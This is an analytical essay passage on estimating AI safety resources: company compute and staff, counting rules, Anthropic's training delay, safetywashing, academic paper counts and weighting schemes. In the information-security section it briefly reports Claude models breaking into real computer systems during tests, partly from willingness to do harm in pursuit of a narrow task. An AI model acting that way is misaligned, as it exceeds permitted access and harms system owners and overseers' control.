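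The most useful disclosure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power (compute) between 13 and 20 July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a small sample, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor metrics of this kind.

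Outsiders may still learn little from such checks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A total for safety spending would reveal much less to competitors, so companies have a weaker excuse for keeping it secret.

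A promise of compute is even less reliable than an estimate. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more chips, because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023.

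Other public statements are too vague to use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which could mean 6% or 40%. Safety indexes, such as the Future of Life Institute's, grade AI companies' practices and policies, and those grades can't be added to a resource total. Companies also describe themselves differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, and concluded that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

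### Three counting rules

Suppose an assessor could see everything a company does. They would still have to decide which of it to count, and there are at least three rules they could use:

- **The name rule** counts everyone on a team whose name refers to safety or alignment.
- **The purpose rule** counts work whose stated aim is to reduce the risk.
- **The profit rule** counts only work that the company wouldn't have done anyway to make money.

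The table applies each rule to the same six cases, taking the problem to be all catastrophic AI risk.

| Case | Name rule | Purpose rule | Profit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Only if the alignment team does it | Mostly no | No |
| Misuse filters | Only if a safety team runs them | Those against catastrophic misuse | Only the part that customers, courts and regulators don't demand |
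| Information security | No | Protecting models from theft and containing them | Only the part that the business doesn't need |
| Interpretability | Usually | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Depends on the team's name | Yes | Only those that laws and customers don't require |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | No | Yes | Yes, unless the gap would have occurred anyway |

The name rule is the quickest to apply but the easiest to manipulate, since a company could double its count by renaming a department. Names can also be a poor guide to what a team does. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of its alignment team, lists training the company's model Claude to be helpful and developing its ideal persona among the team's tasks, alongside work on the risks of future models. Customers also pay for a helpful assistant with a pleasant manner. A strict name rule would leave out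 the team described in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, because a "red team" is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, even though this team tests what AI systems can do in areas such as cyberattacks and produces evidence of emerging risks.

Misuse filters are programs that block dangerous requests, such as for help making a bioweapon. If the problem is misalignment alone, they don't count under the purpose rule. Most of the cost of an ordinary filter doesn't count under the profit rule either, because a chatbot that helped criminals would bring lawsuits and bad publicity. But Rojas reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improved. The pause probably cost it sales, so at least some of this work goes beyond what was profitable in the short term.

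Information security is harder to divide into safety work and ordinary business. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even if it had no interest in safety. But that protection also reduces catastrophic risk, because a thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards. Some security work is also relevant to misalignment. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude models got into real computer systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Keeping a test system off the internet is therefore both routine security work and a way to contain a model that might misbehave.

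Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the easiest work to count as safety work. It may help a company find faults in its products, but its main stated aim so far has been to understand and control AI systems.

### Does it matter that the work is profitable?

The profit rule, which gives a company no credit for safety work that protects its own business, is the wrong rule for measuring neglectedness. If a company solves a problem in order to sell more subscriptions, the problem is still solved, and a donor who pays another team to solve it again gets little for the money. The rule suits someone who wants to know how much a company is sacrificing for safety.

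Commercially motivated safety work is a form of indirect effort, so an assessor who uses the profit rule has to lower their estimate of solvability to match. Otherwise AI safety will look more neglected than it is.

A company's motive for doing safety work matters more when forecasting how much it will do. Work that pays for itself will probably grow with the company's revenue, but other work can disappear when the leadership changes its mind, as OpenAI's team did. Donors should also consider which work companies will do without help. Funding better instruction following would mostly save an AI company money, while funding research with no obvious product might lead to work that companies wouldn't otherwise do.

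### A delay as a contribution

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model weights, and that no incident had prompted it. The company may extend the delay if its progress by January is too slow. It is giving up mostly time, so the delay does not appear in any budget.

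One way to estimate the delay's cost to Anthropic is by lost revenue. Mowshowitz gives revenue growth of about 45% from the second quarter to the third, or roughly $5.2 billion. If the delay set growth of that size back by six weeks, the company would lose about $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue. That is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and expects to make up some of the time. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

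The benefit to the field looks much smaller than the possible cost. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Donors are committing about $1.65 billion to AI safety in 2026, or $4.5 million a day, so two or three more days would allow another $9 million to $14 million of work.

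Counting the delay as $2.4 billion would record what a company gave up, which can be a hundred times what the delay contributes to solving the problem. It is better to leave the delay out of the annual total and move the deadline instead. The staff Anthropic transferred belong in the headcount for as long as they stay. If 100 people moved for only six weeks, they would add about 12 FTEs to the year's total.

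Anthropic also announced a smaller-sounding measure, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this while AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the training run would not have started in November even without the pause, and the delay counts for nothing under the profit rule. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public false claim. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers, which would be an expensive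 way to keep up a pretence. The transfer is the better evidence, but it shows only that Anthropic is spending more on safety, and the length of the real delay remains uncertain.

The company had temporarily changed its pace before. In Fortune's (2026) coverage of those changes, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but asked for predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". An assessor also needs pacing to be predictable and verifiable, because nobody can forecast the resources a company will commit when it decides case by case.

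### Research that helps both safety and capabilities

Much company research makes models both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, helped develop this method to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It later helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought AI companies a great deal of money to build more powerful systems.

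Capabilities research can help safety in return. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI built carelessly or used maliciously. He also argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

An assessor who uses gross counting adds up all the work that helps safety and ignores any harm it does. With net counting, they subtract the harm:

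net contribution = safety work done − safety work lost because danger arrives sooner.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training method that helps safety as much as $10 million of direct effort would. If the method also brings dangerous systems forward by one day, the field loses $4.5 million of work at the 2026 rate, and the net contribution is $5.5 million. If it brings them forward by three days, the loss is $13.5 million and the net contribution is −$3.5 million. Even a safety team's well-intentioned project can make a negative net contribution if the time lost is worth more than the safety gained, and nobody can measure a shift of a day or two with much confidence.

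Net counting is the right way to decide whether to fund a project, but it doesn't work well for a resource total. The total is a proxy for how many of the good opportunities other people have already taken, and speeding up AI doesn't make any of those opportunities available again. It makes the problem more urgent, which belongs in the estimate of scale or in the deadline. An assessor who also subtracts this harm from the resources counts it twice. The subtraction can also make the total negative, and the crowdedness score then can't be calculated because it depends on the total's logarithm.

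Gross counting can also mislead if it counts the full cost of a dual-use project as safety spending. In the example, the total should rise by $10 million, not $100 million.

### Do safety benchmarks track anything besides capability?

To decide how much credit a project deserves, an assessor might look at whether it improved the company's scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests run on many models. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether such scores measure anything separate from general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, by calculating how closely the two were correlated across dozens of models and a range of safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities, and also with the amount of compute used in training. A company could therefore build a bigger model, see its safety scores rise and present the rise as progress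 on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

How much this matters depends on the size of the correlation. In a simple linear regression, the square of the correlation is the share of the variation in models' scores that capability accounts for. If a benchmark's correlation with capability were 0.9, capability would account for 81% of the variation, and one could infer little about the company's safety team from a higher score. If the correlation were 0.3, the share would be 9%.

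The paper proposes defining AI safety, within machine learning research, as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress in capabilities. This is a good standard for deciding what a safety team should work on, but it leaves out too much for counting the resources devoted to safety. If bigger models make fewer false statements, that part of the problem is shrinking as a by-product of other work, and an extra dollar spent on it does less good.

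We also can't tell from a correlation across models why safety scores rose. The companies with the most compute also tend to have large safety teams, so their models could do well on both kinds of test for separate reasons. A low correlation is weak evidence by itself, since a benchmark that measured nothing useful would have one too.

People also use "safety-washing" for conduct unrelated to benchmarks. The reader who doubted Anthropic's training delay asked whether it was safety-washing, meaning a normal business decision that the company had presented as a sacrifice. Correlations can't settle that kind of question. Settling it would require internal schedules from before the announcement, which an evaluator with access like an employee's might be able to see.

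### How much weight company work deserves

There is a good case for counting company safety work in full. Company researchers study many of the same questions as nonprofits, and they can change the models that might cause harm. Their results can also spread. Amodei writes that other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and that competitors take an interest in a responsible practice when they lose job candidates because of it.

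One reason to discount company spending is that company researchers are expensive, as AI Impacts pointed out years ago. If a company pays $1 million a year for someone who would do the same work at a nonprofit for $200,000, four fifths of the money buys no extra research. Another reason is secrecy. If a company keeps a result to itself, the result may protect that company's models, but everyone else has to rediscover it.

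It is better to discount company work and show it in a separate row than to leave it out, because leaving it out amounts to entering zero, which is certainly wrong. Readers who distrust the estimate can then remove the row. Some assessors still leave company work out, mainly because nobody can check it. A guess that might be off by a factor of ten can outweigh the figures for donors, which are accurate to within about 20%.

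### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below are annual rates for late 2026 and cover the large AI developers. They exclude the delayed training run. They also exclude grants from foundations linked to these companies, because those grants belong with donor funding.

All three assume that each safety employee costs $1 million a year, including shares and overheads, and that a third of Anthropic's operating costs, or $20 billion a year, pays for research and development compute. Both figures are guesses. The remaining assumptions differ:

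- **Low.** This follows the profit rule. Half of the 110 people in McAleese's tables do work that the companies wouldn't do for profit, and that work uses 1% of Anthropic's research compute. Compute at the other companies counts for nothing.
- **Middle.** This follows the purpose rule. The companies employ 240 people on safety, which is McAleese's 110 plus roughly 130 whom Anthropic has transferred. Some of those 130 work on other problems, but McAleese probably missed about as many people elsewhere. Half of Anthropic's 6% of compute goes to catastrophic risks, and the other companies together spend the same amount.
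- **High.** This accepts the companies' own descriptions. They employ 500 people on safety, Anthropic's full 6% counts, and the other companies together spend twice as much on compute for safety as Anthropic does.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $55 million | $240 million | $500 million |
| Compute at Anthropic | $200 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| Compute at other companies | $0 | $600 million | $2.4 billion |
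| **Company total** | **$255 million** | **$1.44 billion** | **$4.1 billion** |
| With $1.65 billion from donors | $1.9 billion | $3.1 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Companies' share of that sum | 13% | 47% | 71% |
| Crowdedness score | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The high estimate is 16 times the low one, whereas the highest total for donors in 2026 is only 1.4 times the lowest. Compute makes up more than 80% of the middle estimate, so learning what the companies spend on research compute would matter much more than finding another 50 safety researchers. If research compute made up half of Anthropic's operating costs instead of a third, the middle estimate would rise to about $2 billion.

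Counting only donors' commitments gives a neglectedness score of 3.6. Adding the middle estimate of safety work inside AI companies lowers the score by about half a point, and adding the high estimate lowers it by 1.1 points. Neither change is large enough to affect most comparisons with problems that receive ten times as much or a tenth as much.

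## Counting academic research in adjacent fields

Lists of donors, safety organisations and company teams leave out most AI research done in universities. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) argues that enough of this research helps with AI safety to make the problem less neglected than headline figures suggest. One such figure, Farquhar's $9.09 million for 2017, excludes anyone who works on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than safety.

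The argument starts from the size of academia. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, while a review of the AI safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. If even 1% of the academics did relevant work, they would outnumber the people in that review by about eight to one.

Leech claims that some capabilities research also makes today's systems safer. Robustness research is the standard example, because a system that fails when its input is slightly noisy is dangerous and hard to sell.

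The next premise is that some work on making today's systems safe will help control far more advanced ones. Leech calls this the mid-term safety hypothesis. Its weak form holds that at least some methods transfer directly, while its very weak form holds that the work may help only indirectly, for instance by convincing sceptical specialists that there is a problem. Research on transparency, which tries to reveal what a model has learned, seems a good candidate for direct transfer. It was central to six of the 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI in a summary that Leech cites.

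If these premises are true, AI safety gets more help than a list of safety organisations would suggest. Leech also predicted that academics would do more safety research over time and might eventually do far more than the people who started the field.

The transfer premise is the easiest to attack, though it requires only some of the academic work to transfer. Leech admits that if short-term and long-term safety turned out to be separate problems, most academic work would be almost irrelevant. A commenter who deploys AI models in hospitals thought that over 90% of research on explaining models' decisions did little to show how the models work. But some academic work has transferred. Academics developed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, and safety researchers have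 used both. The premises seem right to me, but an assessor can't work out from them how many people to add.

### Leech's filter

To get a number, Leech multiplies the size of academic AI research by a relevant share, SR:

SR = C·CS·SL + S·SL

- C is the share of AI research on capabilities.
- S is the share on short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
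- SL is the share of short-term safety work that carries over to long-term safety.

For illustration only, suppose that C is 0.9, S is 0.05, CS is 0.05 and SL is 0.2. Then

SR = (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.009 + 0.01 = 1.9%.

That is about 1,700 out of 90,000 researchers. Nearly half of the 1,700 come from capabilities research, even though only a twentieth of that research overlaps with safety.

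SL appears in both terms, so the answer is proportional to it. The table shows the answer for different values of SL, with the other inputs unchanged.

| SL | Relevant share | Researchers out of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 86 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 428 |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 1,710 |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4,275 |

The highest result is 50 times the lowest, a difference of 3.4 points on the crowdedness score. Nobody has measured SL, and two well-informed people could easily pick values at opposite ends of the table. Leech's method, as Hilton adapted it for his 2022 headcount, gave by far the widest of his three intervals for technical staff.

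The filter also treats all safety-relevant work as equally likely to carry over. Capabilities research that makes a system safer by accident probably carries over less often than research designed for safety. If it carried over half as often, the count of 1,710 people would fall to about 1,300. Both figures count people rather than full-time equivalents, and academics spend much of their time teaching. Leech separately assumes that adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than deliberate safety work, though several readers thought this discount was too small.

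Leech later judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". An assessor who needs a number can at least check one input, S, by counting papers.

### A broad count of safety articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, publishes the broadest count. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or roughly 2% of all AI research. The number of safety-related articles published each year grew by 315% over the period.

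ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses a wide definition, which includes research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. It covers robustness, explainability, bias and alignment with human values. Under this definition, Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles. But the definition leaves out research agendas and most work on public policy, so it misses some of what safety organisations produce.

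To build the count, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers marked 256 of them independently and agreed 75% of the time. ETO then trained a classifier, partly with 83 rough rules, most of which looked for keywords or publication dates. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 73.1% of the articles that the classifier labelled as safety in a test really were safety articles, and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles in the test. These errors work in opposite directions:

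corrected count = 30,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 27,500

That is only 8% lower. The real error could be larger because some of the test articles came from safety conferences and workshops. Safety articles are rarer in AI research as a whole, so false positives probably make up a bigger share of the 30,000. ETO also leaves out unpublished research and articles without an English title or abstract. Even so, the definition matters more than the classifier, since trained readers using the same definition disagreed on a quarter of the articles.

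ETO has updated the count twice. *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. The newest table, in ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

The difference between editions doesn't reliably measure growth. In the previous edition, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or 13,500, had American authors. The American count fell by about 1,700 when ETO dropped 2018 and added 2024, even though American output was growing. A change in ETO's data must explain at least part of the fall, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better information on authors' affiliations.

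According to the same update, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up about 10% of AI research, so the total is about 2 million. Safety's share is then 2.8%. A reasonable value for S is therefore 2% to 3%, about half of the 5% in the example. Setting S to 2.5% lowers the number of relevant researchers from 1,710 to 1,260. Almost two thirds of those 1,260 come from capabilities research that overlaps with safety, and the size of that overlap can't be measured by counting safety papers.

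### Safety papers at the main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) gives a narrower count, which shows how quickly academic interest has grown. It used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The four classes were safety of advanced AI, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the first class. Much of what ETO counts as safety would fall into the second and third.

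In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) made a similar count at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named those communities in its abstract. They also used a narrow definition of safety, and the shares of safety papers they found are close to those from the three conferences.

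| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The 2026 row covers only two of the three conferences because NeurIPS hadn't taken place when the study came out, so a full year would have more papers.

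The match between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks. The ten conferences include the other study's three, and both studies used DeepSeek models that saw only titles and abstracts, so they may share the same mistakes. Silva and Oduro checked their labels with a model from a different developer. For 85% of papers, the two models agreed on whether safety or ethics was a main goal rather than a side note, but much of that agreement could have come from chance, since most papers passed. The cut-off for a main goal matters a lot, since a closer reading removed 31% of the 3,172 safety papers found in a first screening.

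Neither study covers workshop papers, preprints or blog posts, where a lot of safety work appears. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a search that includes preprints. Its author started from about 350 known safety papers, collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those that were clearly about safety. The database has nearly 4,000 papers, though it favours topics close to the original 350.

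These totals don't measure how much work goes into each part of the problem. Of the 2,328 papers at the three conferences, 657 are about interpretability, 457 are about training models to be aligned, and only nine are about control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it has harmful goals. A commenter on Leech's post pointed out that this kind of imbalance is harmless when two approaches are substitutes, but not when safety requires both. A donor interested in control should therefore count only those nine papers, plus any others that would serve the same purpose.

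### What counts of organisations miss

The conference study also looked for safety organisations and funders behind the papers. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on its own list, then used a language model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or credit. For 2026, it retrieved the text of 954 of the 999 safety papers. Only 150 of these, or 16%, had a listed organisation or funder behind them.

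In 2019, five out of nine papers had a tracked connection. Since then, papers with a connection have increased 30-fold, while those without one have gone from four to 804. Anyone following only the known organisations would have seen rapid growth but missed most of it. This fits Leech's prediction, although some of the 804 papers may come from companies that weren't on the list.

The 16% is probably a little low. The study's authors think they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that gives about 167 papers, or 17%. But they were generous in crediting papers to Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, which raises the figure.

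*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* misses these papers, and scaling up its count to include them gives an estimate that is almost certainly too high. If McAleese's 600 technical FTEs wrote the 150 papers and everyone else worked at the same rate, the total would be 600 × 954 ÷ 150, or about 3,800. But safety organisations put much of their work into reports and blog posts, and many of their staff never submit anything to a conference, so they do more than 16% of the research. On the other hand, some of the 150 papers are by academics whose only connection is a grant, and who wouldn't be on McAleese's list.

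The missing work also differs from the work Leech was trying to count, which is done by people who help with safety while doing something else. Papers are in the safety class because their titles and abstracts are about the safety of advanced AI, so most of the 804 probably pass the purpose test. They are direct effort by people outside the usual organisations. An assessor who follows 80,000 Hours and counts only direct effort should still include them, except those only vaguely connected to catastrophic risk. The study didn't score papers on this connection because language models turned out to be bad at judging it.

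Totals based on donors have the same gap. Coefficient Giving appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. University salaries, scholarships and public grants presumably paid for much of the rest.

### From papers to people

The work behind a paper can range from two months of a student's time to a year of a large team's. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) found that the average number of authors on a computer science paper rose from 2.6 in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024. Costs vary even more, since a mathematical proof may need no computing power while an experiment on a large model can cost more than its authors' salaries.

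Counting authors doesn't solve the problem, because most of them work in the field only briefly. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 authors who had written on safety but not on ethics. Only 1,233 of them, or 13%, had more than one paper in the collection, so treating all 9,634 as full-time safety researchers would greatly overstate the work devoted to safety.

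Whether a topic counts as safety research can also change. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then the method was standard practice, so a keyword search that still included it as safety research would have shown a large increase in safety work.

A rough conversion is still possible:

FTEs = papers per year × authors per paper × share of a year each author spends on a paper

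Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025. If each had 4.6 authors, and each author spent a fifth of a year on it (a guess), the papers took 1,282 × 4.6 × 0.2, or about 1,180 FTEs. If 84% of this work had no tracked organisation or funder behind it, as in 2026, about 990 of those FTEs are missing from counts based on organisations. Adding them to McAleese's 1,100 would bring the total to about 2,100 and lower the crowdedness score from 5.9 to 5.4.

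The guess about how long each paper takes matters as much as anything in the data. If authors spend a tenth of a year on each paper, the addition is about 500 FTEs, and if they spend two fifths, it is about 2,000. These figures leave out work on rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere, which could be a lot, since the three conferences in the 2026 study accept only 20% to 30% of submissions.

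ETO's newest count averages about 9,300 articles a year, which the same conversion turns into roughly 8,600 FTEs. This is higher than 1,180 mostly because ETO counts more kinds of research in more places. For a total that covers catastrophic AI risk, it is more sensible to add about 1,000 FTEs in a separate row. The rest of ETO's articles are mostly the adjacent work that Leech described, and an assessor can allow for them when judging solvability.

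## Weighting resources by relevance and quality

Adding 1,000 academics to a count of AI safety researchers treats each of them as equal to someone at a specialist organisation. This is a nominal count, in which every person or dollar has the same weight. In a weighted count, the assessor first multiplies each group by a number for its relevance or quality:

weighted count = sum over all groups of (people or dollars × weight)

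For example, 100 dedicated safety researchers and 1,700 academics whose work helps a fifth as much are equivalent to 100 + (1,700 × 0.2) = 440 dedicated researchers. Using the nominal count of 1,800 instead lowers the crowdedness score by another 1.2 points.

### What a weight should measure

Assessors give low weights for at least three reasons, and they often combine all three into one number. The work may be only partly relevant to the problem. The worker may get less done in an hour than other people. Or it may be work that would have happened anyway.

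When adding up the resources devoted to a problem, analysts should weight them only by relevance and productivity. Work that would have happened anyway should still count because it uses up good opportunities, as profitable safety work at AI companies does.

Weighting resources by both relevance and productivity can count the same shortfall twice. For example, a professor who spends one day a week on AI safety might get a relevance weight of 0.2. If the assessor then multiplies by another 0.2 for productivity, because she publishes a fifth as many safety papers as a full-time researcher, her weight falls to 0.04. That is five times too low, since she publishes less only because she spends less time on safety. The assessor should either measure her output per hour of safety work or use her total output and skip the relevance weight.

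An assessor can count researchers' low productivity twice, once in their weight and again in the solvability estimate. If a field has 1,000 researchers who are each a fifth as productive as a good researcher elsewhere, the weighted count is 200. An assessor might also cut the solvability estimate from 1% to 0.2% because these researchers achieve little. But if progress is logarithmic, doubling the effort solves the same share of the problem however productive the current researchers are. For a donor who could hire good researchers, the cut therefore understates how promising the problem is by a factor of five, or 1.4 points.

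What if the donor can hire only more people like the present staff? Then the weight makes no difference. If N people each have weight w, the weighted total is wN, and one more such person adds w. With progress equal to k times the logarithm of the total, the value of that person is

k · w ÷ (w · N) = k ÷ N.

An assessor who weights everyone in the field at 0.2 but counts the next recruit at full weight will overstate that recruit's value fivefold.

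### The 80% discount

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech assumed that adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than work aimed explicitly at very advanced AI, a weight of 0.2. Academics lose time to paperwork, and their incentives favour quick publication, short-term projects and conformity. Leech meant the discount to be harsh, so that the model would give a low estimate of their contribution. The discount doesn't account for academics' experienced supervisors, their influence on students and policy, or their access to government money.

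Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the discount was probably still too small, though he put roughly 30% weight on Leech being about right. He thought alignment probably requires focused attention, so people trying to do something else won't help much with some of the core problems. He also suggested judging total contributions instead of guessing a discount, and he estimated that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

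That share implies a weight. If D dedicated researchers do a share s of the value-weighted work, and A academics with weight w do the rest, then

s = D ÷ (D + wA), so w = ((1 − s) ÷ s) · (D ÷ A).

With 100 dedicated researchers and 1,700 academics, the implied weight is (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (100 ÷ 1,700), or about 0.025, a discount of 97.5%. This is an eighth of Leech's weight of 0.2.

| Weight for each academic | Weighted total | Share done by dedicated researchers | Crowdedness score |
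|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dedicated researchers only) | 100 | 100% | 8.0 |
| 0.025 (implied by Shlegeris) | 143 | 70% | 7.7 |
| 0.2 (Leech) | 440 | 23% | 6.7 |
| 1 (nominal count) | 1,800 | 6% | 5.5 |

The figure of 0.025 is uncertain because it depends on a count of 1,700 academics, which comes from illustrative inputs to Leech's headcount filter. If only 214 academics did relevant work, Shlegeris's 70% would imply a weight of 0.2. Leech and Shlegeris may therefore disagree about how many academics do relevant work rather than about how much each academic achieves.

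An assessor who trusts a judgement about shares doesn't need to settle this. If 100 dedicated researchers do 70% of the work, the weighted total is 100 ÷ 0.7, or about 143, however many academics there are. The total varies moderately with the share, from 111 if the dedicated researchers did 90% of the work to 200 if they did half.

Judging shares also avoids discounting academics twice for the same reason, which is easy to do in Leech's model. Leech relied on the filter to account for academics who aren't trying to solve the problem, as most aren't. Someone who then raises the 80% discount because academics lack focus may be counting that lack of focus twice. Leech agreed that value weights are better than headcounts, and said he had used headcounts because they were relatively easy.

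### Does the work need focused attention?

This exchange provides little evidence. Leech had listed some useful academic ideas from the previous two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning. Shlegeris counted nine, and pointed out that Leech had also named two seemingly more significant pieces of work that the dedicated community produced in 2019 alone. Leech answered that the nine were just examples he had happened across. The comparison still favours Shlegeris a little, since Leech picked the examples on both sides.

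Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Shlegeris, compared AI safety with animal welfare. A huge academic field studies animals, and some of its research helps to settle which animals are sentient, but the commenter thought it would be strange to conclude from this that animal welfare isn't neglected.

On the other side, one commenter expected progress on hard mathematical and philosophical questions to come by chance, from academics who have the freedom to pursue them and happen to know the right things. They also thought that making a particular advanced system safe would fall to the engineers building it, since only they would understand what it needed. This suggests weighting parts of the problem differently. A weight near zero seems right for work on catching a model that hides its goals, since few people will do that by accident. But 0.2 could even be too low for research on how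 neural networks work, which many people have ordinary reasons to do.

The right weight may also change over time. One commenter thought mainstream AI research had contributed a lot so far but expected it to help less and less, because a growing field branches into areas that have little to do with alignment. If so, a weight based on the past ten years would be too high for the next ten.

One reader guessed that a researcher's work on a relevant topic might be 10% less useful, or 98% less, if the researcher had never thought about catastrophic risk. He thought a large reduction would be a reason to engage with academics, because changing why they do the research could bring huge gains. Raising the weight of 1,700 academics from 0.025 to 0.2 would be equivalent to adding about 300 dedicated researchers.

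Neither weight suits the academics who now write conference papers about the safety of advanced AI, because they are working on the problem deliberately. Safety research has also shifted towards industry since 2020. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do the research themselves, so the weight an assessor gives to company work now matters more than the weight Leech and Shlegeris disagreed about.

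### Ways to set a weight

The most direct method is to ask several experts to divide the credit for past progress among groups, as Shlegeris did informally. They should do this before seeing any headcounts, so that they don't give large groups more credit just for their size. People from specialist organisations and academics may each overrate their own colleagues' work, so the panel needs both. Leech wanted a catalogue of the main insights in alignment, which would let the experts argue about particular results instead of overall impressions.

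Citations are easier to collect, but they measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers. A paper on training chatbots from human feedback may get thousands of citations from people who want better chatbots. Recent work has had little time to collect citations, and internal company research gets none. Citations are therefore most useful for comparing papers on the same topic from the same year.

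An assessor can also sort projects into a few fixed categories, for example with weights of 1, 0.4 and 0. This is quick and other people can check the sorting, but it loses a lot of detail and depends on honest sorting. Governments have used such a system for climate aid for more than 20 years.

### How donors weight climate aid

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of aid projects. Donors tag these projects with "Rio markers", which show whether a project serves the goals of three UN environmental treaties. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the people who tag projects, defines three scores. A project scores 2 if the goal is "principal", meaning the donor wouldn't have funded the project without it. It scores 1 if the goal is "significant", meaning the donor had other main reasons but designed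 or adjusted the project to serve this goal too. Otherwise it scores 0.

The tags are based on a project's stated purpose, not its results. A programme that helps clinics treat more cases of mosquito-borne disease qualifies as adaptation to climate change if its documents give climate change as the reason for the extra cases, but not if they don't mention climate change.

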